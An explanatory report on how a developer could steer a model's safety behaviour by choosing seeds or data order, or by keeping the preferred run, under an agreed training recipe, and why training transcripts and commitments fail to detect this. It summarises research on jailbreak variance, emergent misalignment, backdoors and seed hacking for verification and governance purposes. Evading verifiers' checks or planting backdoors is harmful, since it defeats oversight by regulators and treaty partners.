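# Steering a Model Through Seeds and Data Order Under an Agreed Training Recipe

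## What does a training recipe fix, and what does it leave open?

A training recipe describes the data, code, settings and sequence of stages a developer uses to make an AI model. Two parties might agree on a recipe when rival states promise each other to put their most powerful models through the same safety training, or when a company makes such a promise to a regulator. The other side will want proof that the training happened as described. But a recipe leaves some choices to chance, and a developer that can control those choices has some influence over the finished model, even if it does everything the recipe requires. It can run the whole procedure many times and keep the model it likes best, or it can choose the order in which the model sees the training data.

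Governments have not yet agreed on a shared training recipe. After a summit in September 2026, China and the US agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Researchers have studied how states could verify more detailed agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that states would have to check, among other things, whether a declared model really came from the declared training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario close to the one above, in which a developer submits a plan covering the model's architecture and training data, an international body approves or rejects it, and partial re-runs of the training show whether the developer kept to it. Harack, Trager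 and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but that five years of serious effort could change this. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examined how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check.

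"The developer followed the recipe" sounds like a claim of that kind. How much it rules out depends on how training works.

### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training sets the weights, and the standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or some refinement of it:

1. The program fills the weights with random numbers. This is the *initialization*. The numbers have to differ, because weights that start out identical would keep receiving identical corrections and never learn different things.
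2. It takes a *batch*, a small group of training examples, and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers on that batch are.
3. It computes the *gradient* of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would grow if that weight grew slightly.
4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one *update*.
5. It takes the next batch and goes back to step 2. One full pass through the dataset is an *epoch*, and the program normally reshuffles the data before the next one.

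In symbols, an update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}_k(\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights before the update, $\hat{L}_k$ for the average loss on batch number $k$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The word "stochastic" refers to the batches. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the program estimates it from one batch. If the batches are drawn uniformly at random, the estimate is correct on average, though any single batch can be far off. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) points out that SGD depends on this randomness, which in practice is "rarely tested or enforced".

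### Where chance enters, and the seed behind it

Initialization and shuffling introduce randomness into almost every training run. Other sources of randomness depend on the recipe. Many developers use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during each update so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. Image models often train on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of their data. Developers also have to split the data into training and test sets, usually at random. Language models that go through reinforcement learning generate the answers they train on by random sampling.

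Bethard (2022) explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* that neural network libraries accept a seed, a single number that starts a pseudorandom number generator. The generator supplies the starting weights, the dropout choices and the contents of the batches. Its output looks random, but the algorithm is deterministic. As Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) note in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, a study of randomness in machine learning software, anyone who has the seed and the algorithm can compute the entire sequence in advance. They also found no consensus among the major frameworks on how to set the seed. Some code takes it from the system clock, and some from a fixed string.

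So thousands or billions of apparently separate accidents can all follow from one number that somebody typed in. (A program may keep several generators with a seed each, but it can derive all of those from a single master seed.) Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, write training as a function in a way that makes the division clear:

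$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_{t-1}, \mathcal{D}, \xi, r_s, t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the model after epoch $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $\xi$ is the settings, such as batch size and learning rate, and $r_s$ is the shuffling seed. An ordinary recipe fixes $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{D}$, $\xi$ and the number of epochs, but leaves open $r_s$ and the random starting point $f_0$.

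Which of these is open depends on the stage of training. In the models studied in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the pretraining seed set both the initialization and the data order. In post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the seed set only the order of the examples, because the weights already existed and dropout was off. This matters for an agreement about safety training, which may cover only post-training. Seeds can visibly affect safety, since two of these models with the same data but different pretraining seeds gave way to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

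### A model with one weight

A small example shows why data order and starting point matter. A model has one weight, $w$, and answers every question with $w$. It trains on two examples, whose correct answers are 2 and 10. The loss on an example with correct answer $a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, so the gradient is $w - a$. The learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves the weight halfway towards the current example's correct answer. Training starts at $w = 0$ and runs for one epoch with a batch size of one.

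If the 2 comes first:

- first update: $0 - 0.5 \times (0 - 2) = 1$
- second update: $1 - 0.5 \times (1 - 10) = 5.5$

If the 10 comes first:

- first update: $0 - 0.5 \times (0 - 10) = 5$
- second update: $5 - 0.5 \times (5 - 2) = 3.5$

Both runs use the same data, the same settings and the same starting weight, and each example appears exactly once. The models differ because each update starts from where the previous one ended, and in this case the most recent example has the largest effect.

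The gap between the two results is $\eta^2 \times (10 - 2)$, or 2. It shrinks fast as the learning rate falls, because it depends on the square of that rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would be 0.0008. Order can still matter in a real run, which has far more than two batches. In the expansion that Shumailov and colleagues use, every pair of batches contributes an order-dependent term of this size, and a run of 1,000 updates has almost 500,000 pairs. With a random shuffle, many of these small effects will tend to cancel, but somebody who picks the order can try to make them add up.

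The starting weight matters too. Suppose that the recipe tells the developer to toss a coin for a starting weight of 0 or 4, shuffle the two examples and train for one epoch. There are four possible models, all equally likely:

| Starting weight | 2 first, then 10 | 10 first, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

### Run selection and chosen data order

Now suppose the developer wants the weight to be as high as possible, for undisclosed reasons. It could follow the recipe exactly and repeat the run until the weight is 6.5, which takes four runs on average. It then submits the last run and does not mention the others. This is *run selection*, which means carrying out several runs of one recipe and submitting only the preferred one.

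Or it could use *chosen data order*, which means skipping the shuffle and putting the 10 last. One run is enough, and the result is 5.5 or 6.5, depending on the coin.

A developer that selects among runs has to complete a training run for each candidate, and can only choose from the models that chance produces. It doesn't need to know why one seed gives a better model than another, as long as it can test finished models for the property it wants. A developer that chooses the data order can use a single run, but it has to know which order produces the effect, and finding that order is a hard search problem in a network with billions of weights.

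Both practices have legitimate uses. Bethard considers the seed a setting like any other and recommends trying several and keeping the best model, as 12 of the 85 language-processing articles in Bethard's survey did. Deliberately ordering the data to help a model learn is also an established technique, called curriculum learning. A verifier therefore cannot treat a second run or a deliberate order as evidence of bad intent unless the agreement covers them.

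Steering a model through seeds or data order usually would not break a recipe written the way developers write them now. The developer would be *nominally compliant*, meaning that it keeps every written rule. Run selection, in which a developer trains several runs and submits one, is nominally compliant because the submitted model's run matches the recipe in every detail and no rule covers the discarded runs. Whether a chosen data order complies depends on the recipe's wording. If the recipe doesn't specify an order, any order complies. If it requires a random shuffle, a developer that arranged the data has broken a rule, but the breach may be hard to show, since an honest shuffle could have produced any order.

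### The developer as adversary

Security researchers have studied the manipulation of seeds and data order for some years, but they have mostly assumed that the culprit is someone other than the developer. Shumailov and colleagues consider an outsider who attacks the developer by slipping code into the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that draws the batches, and reordering the data before they reach the model. In the harder version of the attack, the outsider cannot see the model, so they have to train a stand-in on the same batches and hope that the two make similar errors. Prabhu and colleagues consider attackers who exploit weak random number generators or compromise a software library in the supply chain, generally to make the model worse without anyone noticing. As a remedy, Prabhu and colleagues offer a tool that engineers install to replace insecure random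 functions with secure ones.

Such a tool offers no protection if the engineers' own organization wants to steer the model. A developer steering its own model doesn't need a stand-in for it, because it can read the weights and compute the loss directly. It can also choose the seed, stop a run halfway, test the finished model as often as it likes, delete the result and start over. Its main constraint is the cost of compute, which is high for pretraining a large model and much lower for post-training.

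Work on verification treats the developer as the adversary. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, assume a developer that will lie about its training data if it expects to get away with it, and mention countries that distrust each other's claims about military AI. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, go further and give the malicious party control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. In both papers, though, the developer cheats by making a false statement about the training, because it used data it did not declare or left out data it did declare. A developer that only selects among honest runs does not need to make such a false statement.

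### Commitments and training transcripts

Nearly all of these verification schemes use two tools. The simpler one is the *commitment*. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A developer that publishes the fingerprint of its dataset today can keep the dataset secret, but it cannot show an inspector a different dataset next year without being detected.

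Short numbers such as seeds need an extra precaution, because there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers and a rival could hash them all to find the match. The developer can prevent this by hashing the seed together with a long random mask and revealing both later, a method that *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) describes for fair public draws. A commitment binds the developer only from the moment of publication, so it doesn't show how many seeds the developer tried beforehand.

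The other tool is the *training transcript*, the record that a developer hands to the verifier. The idea was already present in an early proposal for checking rules on large training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In the version of Choi and colleagues, a transcript contains the training data, the code and settings (including the random seeds), and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. In their main experiments, on a small language model, a run had 18,000 updates and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive as a routine check. Instead, the verifier can pick a few segments, train from one checkpoint towards the next with the declared data, and see whether the weights end up close enough to the declared ones. (They will rarely match exactly, because of small differences in how the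 hardware computes.)

Cryptographers want to replace such spot checks with mathematical proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove the developer computed each update on the committed data and weights, and that can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Some designs don't require the developer to hand over its data. In one that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers, the developer commits to a dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset, and auditors can later ask questions about both.

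All of this is evidence about one run. A transcript contains the seed of the run that the developer submitted, but not the seeds it tried and dropped. Liu and Sharma, who tested their scheme on models of up to two billion weights, count the invalid updates in a run, meaning those where the new weights are not what the declared procedure gives for the old weights and the batch. They prove that, with probability 1, a verifier will accept a run with no invalid updates. This rightly ensures that an honest developer never fails the check by bad luck. But the verifier will also accept the hundredth run of a developer that threw away the first ninety-nine, because that run has no invalid updates either. The same is true of a run on a carefully arranged sequence of batches, provided that the declared procedure leaves the sequence open.

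## How much do models trained by the same recipe differ?

Run selection is useful only if the runs differ in a way the developer cares about, and on ordinary test scores they often hardly differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. The models agreed less on individual questions, so two models could get almost the same score while making different mistakes. Their agreement ended at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

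Nobody had trained those models to refuse harmful requests, which is the behavior an agreement on safety training would cover. The most detailed evidence on models that refuse comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested 150 such models on jailbreaks in October 2026.

### 150 models with the same safety training

Chang and colleagues mainly used the billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of language models in several sizes. The collection covers 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each. They put each of these 75 models through the same safety training twice, with a different post-training seed each time, to get 150 models. In this training, a model first imitates example answers, including refusals, and then learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

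Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildGuard, a language model built to classify answers, labelled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's *non-refusal rate* on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals, so a model that refused 15 times out of 20 has a rate of 25%.

These rates can answer two separate questions: how often a model gives way on average, and which prompts it gives way to. For the second, Chang and colleagues took two models at a time and computed the correlation between their lists of rates. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no such relationship. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would fall short of 1. To remove this noise they used a correction that dates from 1904:

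$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \, \rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are their reliabilities, which measure how consistent each model's list is. A reliability is estimated by correlating the rates from a model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers, then adjusting the result upwards because each half has only ten answers. In one group of twelve models, the raw correlation between models from the same pretraining run was 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, so the corrected correlation was 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984.

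The table shows averages over all 25 datasets. For prompts on which one model gave way at least nine times in ten, the last column shows how often the other did too.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining dataset, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 60.9% |
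| Neither the dataset nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three rows was the same for all 25 datasets.

Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from tendencies that almost any two models share, such as refusing the bluntest requests and complying under the strongest attacks. For about a third of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how strong each attack was in general and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtract both. After this adjustment, the correlation was 0.946 between models from the same pretraining run but only 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data. Complete reversals were still rare. On about two prompts in a thousand, one model complied at least 90% of the time while a model from another run on the same data complied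 at most 10% of the time.

Because of these differences, safety testing one run of a recipe provides only part of what a tester would need to know about the next. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Chang and colleagues could also always tell from a model's failure rates which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from, and 50 random prompts were enough for 98% accuracy. That might help a verifier check where a submitted model came from, but only if the post-training stays the same. With different safety data, 50 prompts identified the run only 14% of the time.

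### How often a model gives way

A regulator may care more about how many prompts a model fails to refuse than about which ones. Here the pretraining data mattered more. After correcting for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These estimates are very uncertain (the dataset's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), but on the central estimate about half of the variance came from the pretraining run and the post-training seed, which an ordinary recipe leaves to chance.

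In percentage points, the standard deviation was 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. If somebody estimates the average rate for a dataset from $n_B$ pretraining runs with $n_P$ post-training seeds each, the standard error follows from

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B \, n_P}$$

where $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_P$ are those two standard deviations. For a single model the standard error is 3.44 points. The datasets themselves differed by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. So when Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per dataset. Three pretraining runs bring the error down to 1.99 points, and getting it down to one point would take about twelve.

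The same figures indicate how much a developer could steer a model by choosing seeds. For two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds in both stages, the difference between their average rates has a standard deviation of almost five points.

Changing the post-training seed barely changed which prompts got through, but it moved the average rate nearly as much as a new pretraining run did. These findings are compatible because a correlation is unaffected by a shift that raises all the rates together. Under an agreement that covers only post-training, chance will probably show up mainly in the average. Chang and colleagues separately tested another one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, changing only the seed of the second post-training stage. Among three seeds, the refusal rate varied by between 2.8 and 7.6 points, depending on the set of prompts.

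Chance has a large effect compared with the choice of pretraining data, but in one test it had a smaller effect than the choice of safety data. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public safety data, models built on the same pretraining run correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. Almost all of the drop in correlation came from one source of prompts, and the original safety data had included training examples from that source.

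### Running the same seed again

An obvious response is to specify the seed in the recipe. To test how much this would achieve, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed. The reruns used the same code, data and data order, and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. They then post-trained each rerun with four seeds.

Models from these three runs, which shared a seed, correlated with each other at 0.844 on average. Models trained on the same dataset with different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814, and models from the same pretraining run at 0.985. Sharing a seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. The weights also diverged, and the first rerun ended 94% as far from the original as two runs with different seeds ended from each other. Tiny variations in how the hardware computes were enough to cause these differences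 between runs.

Two further runs separated the effects of initialization and data order, both of which the pretraining seed controls. One combined the first model's initialization with the second model's data order, and the other did the reverse. Pairs that shared only the initialization correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order, while pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. With only four pretraining runs, the comparison could have missed a small effect, but neither initialization nor data order can have had much influence on which jailbreaks work.

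A rule that fixes only the seed would therefore be weak for pretraining. A developer could train repeatedly with the agreed seed, get a noticeably different model each time and keep the one it likes. A verifier that repeated an honest developer's run would also get a different model, so a mismatch would not prove that a developer had broken the rule.

Post-training was far more repeatable. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same starting weights with the same seeds, changing only how they spread the work over the processors. The corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999, and the refusal rate on any one source of prompts shifted by at most 2.23 points. At this scale, fixing the post-training seed left a developer much less variation to choose from. These experiments left out reinforcement learning, where this may not hold because a small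 early difference can change the answers the model later trains on.

### Fine-tuning and misaligned behaviour

Seeds also affect safety when developers fine-tune a finished model on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers. They repeated each combination with five seeds and sent every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. A model's harmfulness score is the share of those requests it fulfilled.

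Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in all four combinations, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. At the extreme, the smaller model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data. Part of such a gap can be measurement noise, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested a single model five times, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the same model often refuses a prompt on one attempt and complies on another. Chang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by collecting 20 answers per prompt, which left only 0.15 points of sampling noise in a model's average.

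*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it by fine-tuning 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They used two seeds and scored how well aligned the answers were from 0 to 10. Fine-tuning on insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one seed.

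A result can be significant with one seed and not the other even when the two effects differ little, so the effect sizes are more informative. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure code lowered the score by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the drops were 3.06 and 4.42 points. Timing also varied: in one model with 235 billion parameters, misalignment stayed undetectable through update 24 of 40 with one seed, but only through update 12 with the other. Two seeds per model are too few to estimate the full spread, but they show that chance can visibly affect the safety of very large models, at least in fine-tuning.

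### What stays the same between seeds

Other properties hardly change with the seed, even when test scores do. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and trained one configuration three times with different seeds. All three of the resulting models reasoned in Greek, as intended, but they scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning test. That spread of 7.7 points was larger than any measured effect of changing the data or the method. The lowest-scoring model also left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

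A much smaller model shows a similar split between results that vary with the seed and results that hold across seeds. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe gave helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2. On a test of whether the model describes its own identity correctly, the same three runs failed 46, 30 and 59 times. But when the developers added a type of example that had been missing from the data, correct refusals on one test rose from 34 to 64 out of 64, and that result held across seeds.

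These results may mean that seeds matter less the more strongly the training data favor one outcome. Fraser and colleagues' results fit this, since fine-tuning always raised harmfulness and only the amount varied. An experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) fits too. It gave copies of a partly trained model different text for the last stretch of pretraining, equal to about 1% of the text the model had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, a copy trained on ordinary web text and one trained on safety-related text refused harmful requests about equally often. Further identical post-training then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and 24.0 points for the safety-text copy. Across three post-training seeds, the standard deviations of those drops were only 0.8 and 0.1 points. The experiment also shows that models with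 similar test results can respond differently to the same further training.

If this reading is right, a developer that relies on luck would struggle to get a model that ignores its safety training altogether. The developer would be more likely to succeed in changing borderline behaviour, such as how often the model gives in to difficult prompts and which prompts it gives in to.

### Judge errors and model size

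The numbers from Chang and colleagues depend on an automated judge that made many mistakes, mostly by labelling refusals as non-refusals. The average non-refusal rate of the 150 models was 52.8% by the judge's labels. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand, and correcting for the errors they found lowered the average to 27.8%.

Errors of this kind could in principle create the main result, because models from the same pretraining run write very similar answers and the judge might repeat the same mistake on both, making them look more alike than they are. To check, the two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. On these answers, the raw correlation was higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, by 0.156 using the authors' labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The 95% interval for the authors' figure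 runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect seems to be real but its size is uncertain. The split of variance in average rates is less reliable. With a different judge and no correction for errors, the dataset's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's share rose to 49%.

Model size is the bigger gap in the evidence. A billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the trend with size is unclear. The difference in correlation between a shared run and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives some reason to expect smaller differences in larger models. It compares the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again,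 while the smaller ones never did. But similar predictions on ordinary text do not guarantee similar refusals, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that large models can still diverge in fine-tuning.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 150-model experiment at a larger scale, and an obvious reason is the compute required. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters each, none of which learned to refuse. Chang and colleagues put the compute at about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor per run. Even in fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, researchers often use only one seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a study of emergent misalignment, covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with a single seed each, because more would have taken too much compute. Its error estimates therefore leave out most of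 the variation between runs.

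## What does a developer gain by training many times and keeping one run?

The gain depends mainly on how common the desired property is among the models that the recipe produces. Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible runs have it. One run lacks the property with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent runs all lack it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability that at least one of them has it is therefore

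$$P = 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

The bound $Np$ would hold even if the runs were not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

If one run in a hundred has the property, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If one run in a million has it, the chance for 300 runs is 0.03%. When a fraction $p$ of runs has the property, a developer needs about $3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one, which is three million for a one-in-a-million property.

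So selection can make a property at most $N$ times as likely as it would be in a single run. This helps a lot when the recipe already produces the property now and then, but very little when it almost never does. A *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, will usually be in the second group. For example, a developer might want its model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain string of nonsense characters, and safe code otherwise. Ordinary training data doesn't connect that string with insecure code. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a link arises by accident, but it is presumably so rare that no practical number of reruns would produce it.

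A developer that would settle for any weak spot has better prospects. In the experiment with 150 safety-trained models, two models from different pretraining runs on the same data gave completely opposite responses to about two jailbreak prompts in a thousand. At that rate, the developer could expect to find a few weak spots by comparing just two runs on a few thousand prompts. But where the weak spots are is random, and the developer has to find them by testing.

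The search gets harder quickly as the developer adds requirements. Suppose a developer wants ten independent properties, each of which appears in half of all runs. On average, one run in 1,024 has all ten, so 1,000 runs have a 62% chance of including one. With twenty properties, the chance falls to 0.1%. Doubling the number of runs lets the developer require roughly one more property at the same odds.

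### The best of N runs

Many of the things a developer might care about, such as how often a model refuses, are matters of degree. If the scores of different runs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of $N$ runs will on average lie $e_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where

$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single run scores below $x$. The formula adds up all the ways one of the $N$ runs can score $x$ while the other $N-1$ score below it.

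The last column of the table applies this to the models of Chang and colleagues. Between runs of one recipe, their average non-refusal rates had a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points, or about 2.1 if only the post-training seed changed. (The last column is a rough calculation from those figures, which Chang and colleagues did not make themselves.)

| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain from post-training seeds alone, in points |
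|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.1 |

A developer that post-trained one pretrained model 100 times could thus expect to shift its non-refusal rate by about five points in either direction. Repeating the pretraining as well would raise this to between eight and nine points, at a far higher cost. Five points is more than the standard deviation between pretraining datasets, but much less than the effect of changing the safety data. The estimate is uncertain because its inputs come from small models and an error-prone judge.

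The gain grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from 10 runs to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7, although each step takes ten times as much compute.

The formula fits real training runs fairly well. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the formula predicts a best score of about 90.9%. The actual best was 90.83%. In a set of 500 longer runs, the best seed reached 91.41%, compared with a prediction of about 91.3%.

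The formula fails when the distribution is lopsided. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, fine-tuned a pretrained image model with 500 different seeds. The best run was 0.01 points more accurate than the average, while the worst was 0.15 points less accurate. A developer would have gained almost nothing by keeping the most accurate of those runs, but could have shifted accuracy further by keeping the least accurate.

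### How much of a high score is luck?

A test score reflects how good the model is and also how lucky it was on the test. If a developer keeps the run with the highest score, it tends to pick a model that is better than average and that was also luckier than average. When both parts vary normally and independently, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

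where $\sigma_T$ is the spread of the models' true scores and $\sigma_E$ is the noise of the test. Suppose that both are 2.1 points. The measured scores then have a spread of about 3.0 points, so the best of 100 runs will seem to lead by about 7.4 points, but only half of that is real. The other half tends to disappear when somebody tests the model again with fresh questions. Chang and colleagues sampled so many answers that a lead chosen on their measurements would be almost entirely real, at least for the prompts they used.

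A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, was largely about this distinction. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models. The case is evidence that developers select among candidates on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much they can gain from seeds, because the versions may not have been reruns of one recipe.

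Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to find out how much luck could contribute. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so part of the 38-point gap may be luck too.

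LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected several of the criticisms in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for. It estimated the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

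LMArena had a good point about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. By the best-of-N formula, the first gain requires a spread of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27, so the result depends heavily on the assumed spread. But fresh votes can remove only the part of the gain that came from luck, so a version that voters really do prefer will stay ahead. LMArena accepts this and considers it a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

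Similarly, a verifier of safety training can retest the submitted model and get an unbiased score, but the model will still have whatever real differences the developer's selection favoured.

### Seed hacking

Bao and Bindschaedler examined *seed hacking*, in which a researcher picks lucky seeds to make a new method look better than an old one. They studied it in differentially private training, which adds random noise to every update so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's data. The noise also makes results more variable. When they trained an image classifier from scratch with 500 seeds at one privacy level, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%.

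They used their 500 fine-tuning runs to simulate a dishonest comparison. They drew ten runs at random and presented the best three as the "new" method, with three other randomly drawn runs as the "old" method. All the runs in a comparison came from the same method, so any apparent improvement was false. They repeated this 1,000 times for each privacy level.

A common rule of thumb counts a method as better if its average minus one standard deviation exceeds its rival's average plus one standard deviation. By this rule, the "new" method won 345 times without privacy noise and 402 times at the strictest privacy level. A paired t-test, a more careful check, still gave 141 and 191 false wins in the same two settings. With honestly chosen seeds, Bao and Bindschaedler would have expected about 50 false wins.

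The models in this test hardly differed. At the strictest privacy level, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. Choosing three of the ten runs therefore produced a statistically significant result without changing the model in a way that most users would notice. Researchers can also select runs without intending to. Picard points out that the main computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and that people who keep adjusting a model until its score improves are also trying new seeds.

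With differential privacy, too, selecting a seed does damage even if the chosen model is good. The seed determines the noise, and the privacy guarantee depends on outsiders knowing only the noise's general distribution. An attacker who knows or can reproduce the developer's criterion for picking the seed also knows something about the noise, and the guarantee no longer holds. Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that the seed has to be truly random here, although they see a reasonable argument for choosing the best seed in ordinary training.

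### What do extra runs cost?

For most models with published figures, repeating the post-training is far cheaper than repeating the pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining the language model of that name took about 235,000 processor-hours and post-training about 4,000, at an average price of about €2 per hour. At that price, 100 rounds of post-training would cost about €800,000, and 100 rounds of pretraining about €47 million.

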